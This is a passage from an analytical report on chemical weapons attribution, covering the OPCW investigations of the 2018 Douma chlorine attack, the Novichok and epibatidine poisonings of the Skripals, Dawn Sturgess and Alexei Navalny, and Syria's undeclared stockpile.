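The FFM published its 106-page final report on 1 March 2019, according to SIPRI. The FFM found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, and thought the chemical was probably chlorine gas. It said the gas could have come from the two cylinders. The National's *Chlorine used in attack on Syria's Douma* adds that the FFM found no evidence of nerve agents, which some parties had alleged were used.

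The FFM's findings were open to dispute. The mission was sure only of "reactive chlorine", a term that also covers the active ingredient of household bleach. Without samples from the bodies, it also could not link the victims' symptoms to a particular chemical.

The IIT went much further in January 2023, concluding that at least one Syrian air force helicopter, under the control of the Tiger Forces, had dropped both cylinders. It identified 43 of the dead by name: 7 men, 17 women, 9 boys and 10 girls. The team could not enter Douma, so it worked from 70 samples, 66 witness statements and more than 19,000 files.

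The IIT's chemical evidence points to concentrated chlorine gas, not just the presence of chlorine. Chlorine attaches to phenols, compounds found in many building materials, one atom at a time. According to the IIT's chemist, bleach can add three chlorine atoms, but adding a fourth takes concentrated chlorine gas. Laboratories found the compound with four chlorine atoms in concrete from the room below the roof cylinder, and in paint and a pillow cover near the other cylinder.

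The concrete is weaker evidence than the paint and the pillow cover, which the FFM collected itself. An outsider collected the concrete on 8 April, and it did not reach an OPCW laboratory until late July. Some pesticides contain the four-atom compound, but they also contain a five-atom relative that the laboratories did not find.

A second test used wood. Pine from the basement of the apartment block and from the bed in the flat contained the same two chlorine compounds, and chlorine gas is the only single chemical that produces both. One laboratory then exposed pieces of the wood to more chlorine. The level of one compound rose a hundredfold in some pieces but only about fivefold in others, so the second group had already reacted heavily. The most heavily exposed pieces came from floor level, where a gas heavier than air, such as chlorine, would collect.

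The IIT used two computer models of how gas would have spread through the apartment block. The second floor would have become deadly within a minute of the cylinder breaking, and every floor within three minutes. Many residents were sheltering in the basement from the bombing. People in Ghouta had learned to climb to higher floors in a gas attack, because most war gases sink, but this time the gas came from the roof. That would explain why most of the dead lay on the stairs and on the first and second floors. The models assume that the cylinder released its chlorine quickly, so they cannot prove that it did. A film from about an hour after the attack is better evidence. It shows that the end of the cylinder was white, and by the next day it was yellow again. Liquefied gas that escapes quickly chills its container, and the IIT concluded that the white coating was probably frost.

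### How far the cylinders fell

The damage to the roofs gives a rough idea of how fast the cylinders were moving. An expert estimated that the first one struck at about 55 metres per second. Without air resistance, an object would have to fall

h = v² / 2g = 55² / (2 × 9.8) ≈ 154 metres

to reach that speed. The IIT's simulations, which include air resistance, give about 175 metres, or more if the cylinder hit a wall first. The second cylinder must have fallen at least 140 metres to break through the roof. It must also have fallen less than about 1,000 metres, or it would have damaged the bedroom floor as well.

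These figures rule out a drop from a neighbouring building. The apartment block had no taller neighbour, and the other building's taller neighbour was only about 16 metres higher. A replica cylinder dropped from that height did not break through a replica roof. The cylinders' fixed fins were also too wide for the home-made cannons that rebels used.

Aircraft observers recorded five Mi-8/17 helicopters leaving Dumayr airbase between 19:00 and 19:23. Five were circling over Douma between 19:10 and 19:38, and the IIT places the attack between 19:10 and 19:40. Russia also flew this type of helicopter in Syria and had forces at Dumayr. The IIT attributed the flight to Syria because it had no conclusive evidence of another air force's helicopters over Douma, and because the Syrian air force had assigned seven helicopters to the Tiger Forces at Dumayr. The evidence that a helicopter was involved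 is therefore stronger than the evidence that it was Syrian.

Russia objected that Syrian helicopters did not fly below 2,000 metres over towns, for fear of ground fire. The IIT replied that the attack came after sunset, when helicopters were harder to see. An earlier IIT report had suggested that pilots would fly at about 4,000 metres in daylight to reduce the risk. The objection makes a low flight somewhat surprising but does not explain the holes in the roofs.

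### The engineer who disagreed

In May 2019 a group of British academics published a leaked assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector and engineer who had examined sites in Douma. Henderson thought both cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft.

He argued that a falling cylinder would have gone all the way through the roof. This one had stopped with its nose in the hole, so he inferred that someone had placed it in an existing crater. At the other site, he could not explain how the cylinder could have passed through the hole with its valve intact and ended up on a bed that was not under the hole.

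The IIT answered both points. Henderson had assumed a drop of at least 500 metres, which would produce a speed of up to 99 metres per second, and gave no reason for that minimum. If a cylinder dropped from 500 metres would have gone through the roof, the natural conclusion is that this one fell from lower down. The second hole was 166 centimetres long. The cylinder and its frame had originally measured about 167.5 centimetres, but the impact had bent and torn the frame, leaving it about 150 centimetres long.

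The IIT's explanation of how the cylinder ended up on the bed is less complete. Its experts thought the cylinder could have hit the bedroom floor at low speed, bounced and turned over. The damage to the room fits this, but the IIT showed only that it was possible and did not reproduce the bounce in an experiment. It also said that the cylinder was no less likely to land on the bed than anywhere else in the room. This is a fair reply to anyone who finds the position suspicious in itself, but it leaves open how likely such a bounce is.

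The hand-placement theory also has problems. Each cylinder weighed nearly 300 kilograms with its frame and a full load. Someone would have had to carry two of them up several flights of stairs during heavy shelling without being noticed, and find or make two suitable holes. Even if Henderson were right, there could still have been gas. A rebel could in principle have opened a full cylinder on the roof, which would have left the same chemical traces and killed the same people. The chemical evidence therefore counts against a hoax with bleach but not against hand placement, and the case against hand placement depends on the roofs and the cylinders.

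Fernando Arias, the OPCW's Director-General, said that Henderson's assessment was left out of the FFM's report because it "pointed at possible attribution" and so fell outside the FFM's remit, SABC News reported. This is one of the OPCW's weaker answers, because the three expert studies that the FFM commissioned pointed to a culprit just as clearly. All three concluded that the falling cylinder had made the hole in the roof of the apartment block, and only one side had aircraft. The separation of use from blame was meant to make findings easier to accept, but it had given critics grounds to say that the OPCW applied it to one side only.

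### The chemist and the toxicologists

In June 2018, Brendan Whelan, a chemist on the FFM's team, wrote to senior OPCW officials that an edited draft of the interim report misrepresented the evidence. The draft said the cylinders had probably released chlorine or a similar chemical, but in his view the laboratories had found only traces of chlorine compounds, which bleach or other ordinary sources might have left. WikiLeaks published his email in November 2019.

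His protest had some effect. The interim report of July 2018 said only that the laboratories had found various chlorinated compounds and that work on them was continuing. The later tests on wood and paint answer much of his chemical argument, as does a sample taken 20 metres from the entrance to the apartment block, in which the laboratory found no reportable level of chlorinated phenols. But the chemical section of the IIT's report does not give the amount of each compound found, although the IIT published such figures for rust in its later report on Kafr Zeita.

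WikiLeaks also released the minutes of another meeting, in June 2018, at which members of the FFM consulted toxicologists in Germany. The toxicologists thought the symptoms in the films did not match chlorine exposure. Chlorine has a strong smell and people normally run from it, yet victims lay close together, not far from cleaner air. The toxicologists also thought that such heavy foaming at the mouth should have taken longer to develop. The FFM's final report did not mention their view.

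At moderate concentrations, chlorine takes three or four hours to fill the lungs with fluid, but above 400 parts per million it kills within minutes. The IIT had information that the concentration in the apartment block reached at least 1,000 parts per million. A toxicologist who had not worked on the case before found the witnesses' accounts consistent with a sudden, highly concentrated release.

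This makes chlorine a credible cause of the deaths, but it does not explain why the FFM left out the June consultation. The IIT's section on symptoms does not mention the consultation either. It lists shrunken pupils, a typical sign of nerve agents, among the symptoms visible in the films, but does not explain how chlorine would cause them. However, the laboratories found no trace of any nerve agent, including in blood samples. Examining the bodies might have settled the cause of death.

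The IIT also considered whether rebels had brought in bodies from elsewhere. It judged from the bodies' stiffness when rescuers carried them out that the people had been dead for no more than about 9 to 16 hours. This rules out deaths from the day before, but stiffness alone would not rule out deaths earlier on 7 April. The IIT saw no wounds on the bodies, however, which makes it unlikely that the day's bombing had killed these people.

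### The leak inquiry

The OPCW opened an inquiry into the leaks in July 2019. Its deputy head, Odette Melono, led the inquiry with help from two outside investigators, according to her *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General* (Melono, 2020). The inquiry, which referred to Henderson and Whelan as "Inspectors A and B", found that they had failed to protect confidential information (OPCW, 2020). It also played down their roles, saying that Henderson was never a member of the FFM and that Whelan left the OPCW in August 2018, before most of the analysis was done. Both men refused to take part in the inquiry.

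Their supporters reply that the inquiry dealt with confidentiality and ignored the substance of the leaks, as *OPCW Tries to Discredit Whistleblowers in Response to Douma Leaks* (2020) argues. They are largely right. How much evidence an inspector saw affects how far to trust his overall judgment, but not whether his calculation about a concrete roof is correct. The OPCW did not publish a detailed reply to Henderson's calculations until the IIT's report, nearly four years after the leak.

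Consortium News' *New Leaks Shatter OPCW’s Attacks on Douma Whistleblowers* (2020) alleges more broadly that senior officials shut out the inspectors who had gone to Syria and distorted key evidence. However, the Arms Control Association's *Russia Disputes OPCW Findings* reports that the investigative website Bellingcat and other outside reviewers thought the leaked documents did not undermine the FFM's conclusions.

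Some of the critics' complaints are about procedure. A critical *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission* argues that the CWC required a final report within 30 days of the team's return, and notes that the OPCW's Executive Council voted down a proposal to have all the team's members brief the Council. The deadline may not apply, because the Director-General had set up the FFM on his general authority. By voting down the briefing, governments deprived the dissenting inspectors of an obvious place to state their case.

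The OPCW has therefore answered Henderson's main calculations and most of Whelan's chemistry. It has not fully explained in public why it omitted the toxicologists' view or who changed the draft interim report. The FFM's three expert studies remain unpublished, so outsiders have to rely on the IIT's summary of them. These gaps are good reasons to criticise the OPCW's openness, but much weaker reasons to think that a hoaxer produced the holes, the frost and the chlorinated wood.

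### Claims of staging

Henderson gave the IIT his assessment, with calculations that other experts could check. The IIT asked Syria for evidence in December 2021 and had received no reply when it published its report. It asked Russia in January 2022, and Russia answered that the IIT had no legal basis.

Russia's account also changed. On 9 April 2018 its military said that it had found no victims and no sign of chemical weapons. Russia and Syria later claimed that the White Helmets, a rescue service in opposition areas, had staged the attack with Western help. By May 2019, however, Russia had told the UN that it did not contest that the cylinders might have contained chlorine. Syria referred to "two chlorine cylinders" when it reported their destruction.

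On 26 April 2018, Russia brought a group of Syrians to The Hague to tell reporters and diplomats that there had been no gas attack. One was an 11-year-old boy seen in a well-known film being doused with water in the hospital. The OPCW had asked Russia to let the FFM interview the Syrians first. Several Western governments stayed away from the event.

Some of these witnesses may have described accurately what they saw. The IIT's toxicologist thought that dust from the bombing could have caused some of the milder breathing problems at the hospital. Someone who saw only those patients might honestly doubt that there had been gas, but could not say what had happened in the apartment block. Russia's campaign used the same approach in January 2020, at an informal meeting of Security Council members. United Nations (2020) records that Maxim Grigoriev, the head of a Russian foundation, presented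 testimony from 15 witnesses. Russia also put a professional disagreement on the programme. Henderson, an inspector, said that by July 2018 the team had had serious misgivings about whether there had been a chemical attack, but stressed that he still held the OPCW in the highest regard.

Russia had also tried to spy on the investigators. On 13 April 2018, Dutch military intelligence caught four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, beside the OPCW's headquarters. The boot of their hired car held equipment for breaking into wireless networks. The Netherlands expelled them and, in October, made the case public. When the officers were caught, the OPCW was dealing with both Douma and the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, so it is uncertain which files they wanted.

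Researchers have studied how the staging claims spread. Tom Wilson and Kate Starbird of the University of Washington examined tweets about the White Helmets from the spring and summer of 2018. They found that the group's critics combined several platforms more effectively than its supporters did, especially by linking to YouTube videos. In 2022 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research organisation, traced false claims about Syria to a core of 28 people, outlets and organisations. Between 2015 and 2021 these posted about 19,000 tweets making such claims, which other users shared more than 671,000 times.

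The second study appeared in a report by the Syria Campaign, which supports the White Helmets. Deciding what counts as disinformation also takes judgment. Neither study shows that Russia directed everyone who repeated its claims, and some people shared Henderson's assessment because they found it convincing.

### What people in Douma said after Assad

While Assad ruled, witnesses in Douma could not speak freely. The IIT received reliable reports that officials or others had threatened doctors, nurses and rescuers. Some witnesses who left the town in April 2018 destroyed or abandoned evidence because they feared being searched on the way out.

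After Assad fell in December 2024, survivors gave interviews in Douma itself. Tawfiq Diam, whose wife and four children died in the attack, told the BBC that he had not dared to talk about it before. Early in 2025, medics who had treated the victims told the news agency AFP that security officials had summoned them to Damascus and forced them to deny there had been a chemical attack.

These interviews seriously weaken the denials that medics gave under Assad. They are less useful as new proof of the attack, since people now have reasons to please a government that fought Assad. But the medics' accounts of coercion agree with what the IIT reported two years earlier, when Assad was still in power.

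### Why a visible attack stays open to dispute

The attack left investigators a lot of evidence to test, and critics could question every piece of it. Suppose a correct investigation examines 100 details, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of remaining unexplained because of a bad photograph or a confused witness. The chance that at least one remains unexplained is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. A correct report on an attack as well documented as Douma is therefore likely to contain something odd, such as a cylinder on a bed. An oddity counts against the report only if it would be more likely under another explanation, and that explanation must also account for the rest of the evidence.

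The yellow rain affair shows that outsiders are sometimes right to doubt an official finding, so the OPCW could not reasonably expect people to accept its conclusions on trust. But a government that wants to protect an ally does not have to prove its own account of what happened. It can deny the attack, then say it was staged, and then point to a real disagreement among the inspectors. Other governments that would rather not impose penalties need only conclude that the facts are disputed.

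Syria and its allies had to deny an event at Douma that the world had already seen, whereas the owner of a secret weapons factory has nothing to explain until someone finds it. Their denials did not stop the OPCW from blaming the Syrian air force, but it did so almost five years after the attack, when Assad was still in power.

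## 2018 to 2026: poisonings of individuals with Novichok and epibatidine

The CWC makes no exception for small attacks, so a government that murders one person with a toxic chemical breaks the ban on use, just as it would by gassing a town. In practice, though, an assassination is harder to detect than a battlefield attack, though easier to detect than hidden production. Nobody doubted that dozens of people had died suddenly at Douma, but when one person is poisoned, doctors who examine the victim may mistake the poisoning for a heart attack or a drug overdose. One laboratory can also supply all the poison the killers need.

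### Salisbury and Amesbury

Sergei Skripal was an officer in Russian military intelligence, the GRU, who spied for Britain. Russia convicted him, then released him in a prisoner exchange in 2010, and he settled in Salisbury, England. On 4 March 2018 passers-by found him and his visiting daughter Yulia collapsed on a bench. The emergency services first suspected an overdose. Nick Bailey, a detective who had gone to Skripal's house, also fell seriously ill. All three survived.

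Chemists at Porton Down identified the poison as a Novichok. On 12 March the prime minister, Theresa May, told Parliament that either the Russian state had attacked the Skripals or it had lost control of its nerve agent. Russia did not explain which had happened, and two days later May held the Russian state responsible.

Britain then asked the OPCW to check which chemical had been used. OPCW experts took blood from the three patients and collected samples around the city, and on 12 April the organisation confirmed Britain's identification. Its public summary did not name the chemical or say where it came from. As with the later visits to Ukraine, the OPCW had been asked for technical assistance and not to decide who was responsible.

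On 30 June Dawn Sturgess, a 44-year-old mother of three, sprayed herself with what she thought was perfume at the flat of her partner, Charlie Rowley, in nearby Amesbury. Both fell ill that day, and the police again suspected drugs at first. Porton Down identified Novichok four days later. Rowley survived, but Sturgess died on 8 July. The BBC report *Putin 'morally responsible for Dawn Sturgess death'* says Rowley had found the bottle in a charity bin shortly after the attack on the Skripals.

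By then detectives were working through about 11,000 hours of security camera footage. They identified two men who had flown in from Moscow under the names Alexander Petrov and Ruslan Boshirov, visited Salisbury on 3 and 4 March, and flown home on the evening of the 4th. Swabs from their London hotel room contained traces of Novichok. On 5 September, 185 days after the attack, prosecutors announced charges against them. The two men told Russian television that they were tourists who had wanted to see the cathedral spire.

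Journalists at Bellingcat and the Russian website The Insider used leaked Russian records to identify the first two suspects. The BBC explainer *Novichok inquiry* gives their names as Anatoliy Chepiga and Alexander Mishkin, both intelligence officers, and names a third suspect, Denis Sergeev, who had been in London under the name Sergey Fedotov. No court has tried any of them, because Russia does not extradite its citizens.

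### What the Sturgess Inquiry decided

A public inquiry into Sturgess's death began in March 2022 under Lord Hughes, a former Supreme Court judge. Hughes published his findings in *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry report* (2025) on 4 December 2025, more than seven years after she died. Serjeants' Inn Chambers' *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry* (2025) summarises his findings that GRU members tried to kill Skripal, that President Vladimir Putin authorised the attempt, and that the attackers recklessly threw away the bottle. Hughes held everyone involved, including Putin, morally responsible for Sturgess's death. He also found failings in how British officials had managed Skripal's case. But according to Coast FM's *Salisbury novichok poisonings* (2025), he did not think it was unreasonable to judge that Skripal was at no significant risk. Russia called the findings "tasteless fairy tales".

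The evidence against the two visitors is strong because the camera footage, flight records and hotel swabs are consistent with one another. The finding about Putin is an inference. The Spectator Australia's *Putin ‘morally responsible’ for Salisbury novichok poisoning* (2025) gives the reasoning that so sensitive an operation "must have been authorised at the highest level". Nobody has published an order. Hughes also heard intelligence in closed hearings that may support the inference, but outsiders cannot assess it.

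### Older cases that Salisbury explained

In April 2015 the Bulgarian arms manufacturer Emilian Gebrev collapsed in Sofia, and his son and one of his managers fell ill too. All three survived. A Finnish laboratory found signs of organophosphates, a class that includes both nerve agents and common pesticides, but could not identify a nerve agent. Bulgarian prosecutors closed the case.

After reading about Salisbury, Gebrev asked prosecutors to look at his case again. In February 2019 Bellingcat reported that Sergeev, the third Salisbury suspect, had flown to Bulgaria under his alias a few days before Gebrev fell ill. Prosecutors charged Sergeev and two other Russians in January 2020, but still could not say for certain what the poison was. Without the mistakes in Salisbury, the case would probably have remained an unexplained illness with some evidence of pesticide.

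The Salisbury attack also revived interest in the case of Ivan Kivelidi, a Russian banker who died of poisoning in Moscow in August 1995, as did his secretary, Zara Ismailova. Investigators traced the poison to Leonid Rink, a chemist at the Shikhany branch of the institute that developed Novichok, who admitted selling it. In 2007 a Russian court convicted one of Kivelidi's business associates of the murders after a closed trial. The public learned that the poison was probably a Novichok agent only in March 2018, when journalists published details from the case files.

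The Kivelidi case makes May's second explanation, that Russia had lost control of its nerve agent, more plausible than it sounded. A private killer had bought a nerve agent from a state chemist, so finding Novichok in Salisbury could not by itself show that the Russian government had ordered the attack. The case against the government depends on evidence about the men who brought the poison, and the Gebrev investigation strengthened it by connecting one of them to an earlier poisoning.

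Kim Jong-nam, the exiled half-brother of North Korea's leader, died on 13 February 2017 after two women wiped a liquid on his face at Kuala Lumpur airport. Security cameras filmed the attack, and Kim told airport staff that someone had attacked him. The women said they thought they were taking part in a television prank. North Korean diplomats said he had died of heart failure, objected to an autopsy and demanded the body. Malaysia examined the body anyway, and 11 days after the attack its police announced that the poison was VX. The police had named four North Korean suspects within a week of the attack, but all four had left the country on the day of the murder.

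### Navalny's first poisoning

Alexei Navalny, Putin's most prominent opponent inside Russia, fell ill on a flight from Tomsk to Moscow on 20 August 2020. The pilot made an emergency landing in Omsk. Doctors there said they had found no poison and diagnosed a metabolic disorder. After two days the authorities let his family fly him to Berlin, where he remained in a coma until September.

On 2 September Germany announced that a military laboratory had found a Novichok in Navalny's samples. Laboratories in France and Sweden found the same. OPCW experts then collected their own samples from him and sent them to two further laboratories, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Confirms Nerve Agent Used in Navalny Poisoning*. The OPCW confirmed the result on 6 October, and the next day France and Germany said there was no plausible explanation other than Russian responsibility.

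The OPCW did not blame anyone for this poisoning or the one in Salisbury. Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* points out that OPCW staff confirmed the nerve agent in both cases without declaring Russia in breach of the CWC.

In December Bellingcat, The Insider, *Der Spiegel* and CNN used phone and travel records to identify officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, who had followed Navalny on his trips. Navalny telephoned one of them, posing as an official who needed a report. The officer said things might have gone differently if the flight had lasted longer. The FSB called the recording of the call a fake.

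Governments tried the treaty's procedure for settling doubts, which gives a member ten days to answer another member's questions. A group of countries put questions to Russia under this procedure in October 2021, according to The Moscow Times (2021). Russia had already used the same clause to demand Navalny's test results and samples from Germany, according to Interfax's *Moscow demands Berlin provide all info on Navalny case within 10 days*. Each side could therefore accuse the other of withholding evidence.

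### The samples from the Arctic

Navalny returned to Russia in January 2021, and the police arrested him at the airport. He died in an Arctic penal colony on 16 February 2024. The authorities said he had felt ill after a walk and died of natural causes. They kept his body for eight days before giving it to his mother.

Somebody took samples from Navalny's body and smuggled them abroad, according to Meduza's *Scientists in five European countries confirmed that Alexey Navalny was killed* (2026), which cites The Insider. In September 2025 his widow, Yulia Navalnaya, said that two laboratories had found evidence of poisoning. On 14 February 2026, 729 days after his death, Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin known from South American frogs. Asked about the delay, the German foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, said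 only that it had been "a complicated process" (Lawless, *Russia poisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny with dart frog toxin*, 2026).

The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) calls the presence of epibatidine "conclusively confirmed" but poisoning only "highly likely" as the cause of death. The five governments attributed the poisoning to Russia because Navalny was in its custody, which gave it the means and the opportunity. Custody is a stronger argument here than chemistry could be, because few people could reach a prisoner in the Arctic without the state's permission. In Ghouta, by contrast, several armed forces might have fired the rockets.

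The samples are the weak point in the evidence, because the governments have not published their results, their methods or any record of who held the samples between the prison and the laboratories. Meduza's *Russia killed opposition leader Alexey Navalny using a rare dart frog toxin* (2026) reports that several laboratories independently reached the same answer. Their agreement makes a laboratory error unlikely, but it would not reveal contamination that happened before the samples were divided. Chemists could reduce that doubt by publishing any breakdown products they found that form only in a living body, as they did for sarin in Syria. Nothing public suggests that anyone tampered with the samples, and a forger would have needed both access to them and a very rare toxin. Still, outsiders have to rely on the governments' word more than they did in 2020, when the OPCW took its own samples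 from a living patient.

Russia asked to see the test results and the chemical formulas before it would comment, even though it had not allowed an independent autopsy. It also told OPCW members that the accusations were "absurd insinuations" and that epibatidine fell outside the CWC, according to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*. Russia argued that only the treaty on biological and toxin weapons applied. That treaty has no inspectors, and a member that suspects a breach has to complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

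The legal argument is weak. On 2 March the OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, replied to the five governments that any toxic chemical used to kill is a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory. He noted in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that Schedule 1 includes two natural toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. He added that researchers had studied epibatidine as a painkiller and abandoned it as too toxic, which makes it hard to argue that a prison doctor gave it to Navalny as medicine.

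Three days later the five governments formally asked Russia for clarification through the Executive Council. Russia answered on 13 March. According to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026), the Council decided to "remain seized of the matter", meaning it kept the question open. France sent a further note on 4 May, 60 days after the request, the earliest point for seeking a special session of the members.

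By late November 2026 the OPCW had published no finding of its own on Navalny's death. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) had urged the five governments to request a technical assistance visit, as Britain did in 2018. Inspectors on such a visit could test for the poison but not identify the killer, and the IIT still had no mandate outside Syria.

The Executive Council did take one practical step, agreeing by consensus to strengthen the OPCW's capacity to analyse natural toxins, as Britain told the members' conference in November (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero). The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* describes the plan as a network of laboratories. The network may shorten the next inquiry if someone can get samples out of the country.

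### How long recognition took

| Victim | Poisoned | Agent publicly identified | Public attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivan Kivelidi | August 1995 | March 2018, over 22 years | Business associate convicted in 2007, about 12 years |
| Emilian Gebrev | April 2015 | Never conclusively | Three Russians charged in January 2020, almost 5 years |
| Kim Jong-nam | 13 February 2017 | 11 days | North Korean suspects named after 6 days |
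| Sergei and Yulia Skripal | 4 March 2018 | 8 days | Britain blamed the Russian state after 10 days |
| Dawn Sturgess | 30 June 2018 | 4 days | Linked to the Salisbury suspects after 67 days |
| Alexei Navalny | 20 August 2020 | 13 days | France and Germany blamed Russia after 48 days |
| Alexei Navalny | 16 February 2024 | 729 days | Five governments blamed Russia the same day |

The two Navalny cases are the closest to a fair comparison because the victim and the suspected government were the same. In 2020 he reached a German hospital in two days, and the German government announced the test result 11 days later. In 2024 Russia controlled the prison, the body and the official cause of death, and the result took two years. Local laboratories also mattered, and Salisbury happened to be close to Britain's chemical defence laboratory at Porton Down. But Bulgaria had no reason to hide Gebrev's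 poisoning, and his case still made no progress until investigators found a suspect through a similar crime elsewhere.

### From the victim to the laboratory

Finding a nerve agent in a victim's blood shows that someone had the agent, but not how much more exists or when and where it was made. In April 2018 Gary Aitkenhead, then head of Porton Down's parent laboratory, said that his scientists had identified the Novichok but not its precise source.

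Chemists can sometimes match the impurities in a sample to a known stock, as they did with sarin from Khan Shaykhun. The OPCW found almost no impurities in the Salisbury agent, which suggested that a skilled laboratory had made it but left chemists little to match. Nobody had a declared Russian sample for comparison either. In September 2018 the OPCW said that it could not tell whether the agent in Sturgess's bottle came from the same batch as the Salisbury agent. Chemistry World's *Public inquiry into death of Dawn Sturgess from Novichok poisoning concludes* reports that Hughes later found that it most likely did, and that it was produced in Russia.

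The amount left in the bottle shows that the attackers had far more Novichok than they needed for one man. British officials said in 2018 that Russia had made and stored small quantities of it within the previous decade. If so, Russia had kept an undeclared programme while inspectors were certifying the destruction of its declared weapons. But nobody could tell from the bottle alone whether the Novichok was made recently or came from an older supply.

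The agent used in Navalny's first poisoning resembled the Novichoks that the OPCW's members had just added to Schedule 1, but it was not itself on the list. Whoever supplied it therefore had access to at least one other member of the family. If the five governments are right about epibatidine, it points to a different line of work, since it is not a Novichok and could not have come from a forgotten store of them. Politis' *EU Sanctions Six Russian Scientists Over Chemical Weapons Programme* reports that in July 2026 the EU imposed sanctions on six Russian scientists over alleged chemical weapons work that included epibatidine. An inspection would have required a location, but for sanctions the EU needed only to identify the people involved.

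Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official, told Meduza that even an inspection would be unlikely to find much, because an ordinary laboratory could have made the toxin and its staff could clean up before inspectors arrived. The law makes the search harder still, because it lets a state hold up to a tonne of Schedule 1 agents, far more than an assassin needs. An inspector who found a small flask of nerve agent in a declared protective laboratory could not prove a violation without showing that it was meant for a prohibited use.

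The source of the poison is best known in the oldest case, because Rink confessed to supplying it. No laboratory identified the agent that made Gebrev ill, so his illness did not prove that anyone possessed a chemical weapon. Kim's murder confirmed that North Korea could obtain VX, but not that it had the 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that South Korea estimates. North Korea has never joined the CWC, so its possession of VX would not break the treaty.

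### Did the attackers want people to know?

The BBC explainer *Novichok inquiry* quotes Hughes's conclusion that the attack on Skripal was meant as "a public demonstration of Russian power". A Soviet nerve agent implicates Moscow in a way that a bullet does not, and other defectors would have understood the message. Kim's killers likewise chose a crowded airport full of cameras.

The choice of poison is weaker evidence of the attackers' intentions than it seems. Few doctors had heard of Novichoks in 2018, so the attackers may have expected the Skripals to pass for overdose victims, as they briefly did. The attackers' false passports also suggest that they did not want to be caught, though a government can want its enemies to suspect it without wanting its officers prosecuted. Investigators can study only the poisonings that somebody recognised, so assassins may seem more careless about secrecy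 than they are.

Concealment explains Gebrev's poisoning and both of Navalny's better than a wish to be recognised does. Gebrev's doctors could not identify the poison. In 2020, Navalny was supposed to be in the air for hours, far from any laboratory that Russia did not control, and the man on the telephone apparently blamed the emergency landing for the plan's failure. In 2024, Navalny died in a closed prison, of a toxin that nobody associated with Russia. The government also held back his body, which it had no need to do if it wanted to send a message. Salisbury is harder to judge. Hughes may have had secret evidence of the motive, but the public evidence is consistent with the attackers wanting either concealment or recognition.

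Whether the attackers expected the poison to be recognised affects what might deter the next attack. After Salisbury, more than 20 countries expelled about 150 Russian diplomats, but Navalny was poisoned two and a half years later. If the planners of that attack expected nobody to recognise the poison, faster laboratories and better access to patients might have deterred them. TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* reports that Russia also lost its place on the Council in 2023 and won only 46 votes when it tried to return in November 2026. But that loss followed the invasion of Ukraine, so the poisonings may have had little to do with it.

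Attribution adds to the gain of an attacker who wants to be recognised. In the illustration used at the start, an attacker who was certain to be named would hold back once the chance of punishment passed 0.2. If being recognised is worth another 5 to him, beyond the original gain of 10, that chance has to exceed 0.3. Better forensic work cannot make up the difference, because he already expects and wants investigators to identify him.

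## 2014 to 2026: the Syrian stockpile that inspectors could not see

Bashar al-Assad's government gassed its opponents and hid part of its stockpile during the same years. Because the government and the weapons programme were the same for both, Syria allows a closer comparison of use and concealment than any other case since 1925. UN investigators took 26 days to confirm that sarin had been used at Ghouta. Inspectors suspected for about 12 years that Syria was hiding munitions, but found them only in May 2026, 17 months after Assad fell.

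### The declaration of 2013

Syria joined the CWC on 14 September 2013, 24 days after the Ghouta attack. It agreed to join under pressure from Russia and the United States, and so avoided American air strikes. According to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It also listed 26 locations connected with its programme. The chemicals were taken abroad in 2014 with other countries' help, and have all since been destroyed. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared.

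Destroying the stockpile probably saved lives. No later attack in the war killed as many people as Ghouta, and seven of the ten attacks that international bodies have attributed to Assad's forces used chlorine rather than sarin, which is much deadlier. Fear of American strikes may also have kept the government from using nerve agents more often. But the destruction covered only what Syria had declared.

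### Twelve years of questions

In 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to compare Syria's declaration with samples, documents and the accounts of Syrian officials. The OPCW eventually recorded 26 outstanding issues, of which it had resolved seven by May 2026. The other 19 involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared or that inspectors could not verify.

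Reuters reported in 2017 that at least 2,000 chemical bomb casings were unaccounted for. Syria said it had converted them to conventional weapons and then used or destroyed them. Syria also claimed that it had never used one of its declared production facilities to make weapons, but inspectors had evidence that nerve agents had been produced or loaded into munitions there. In 2020, inspectors sampled large storage containers and found a pure chemical warfare agent whose presence Syria had not explained.

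The team got some results from a hostile government. By 2021 Syria had amended its declaration 17 times, usually after inspectors confronted it with a contradiction. But a contradiction can show that a declaration is false without showing where the missing weapons are.

In September 2013 the Executive Council authorised the OPCW to inspect any site that a member identified as part of the Syrian programme, which is more than routine inspectors may do elsewhere. Inspectors were limited less by their legal powers than by the need for visas and for someone to identify the sites.

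Al-Bab (2021) describes how Syria used the second requirement. The OPCW proposed talks in Damascus for May 2021. Syria did not reply until August, when it suggested October, and then refused a visa to an expert who had visited repeatedly over the previous seven years. The OPCW answered that Syria had no right to choose the members of the OPCW team. It offered to receive a Syrian delegation in The Hague for a few days, but said this could not replace a visit. The team did not travel to Damascus for the meeting, which would have been the 25th round of consultations, according to the UN's *Syria’s Declaration of Compliance Still Not in Accordance with Chemical Weapons Convention*.

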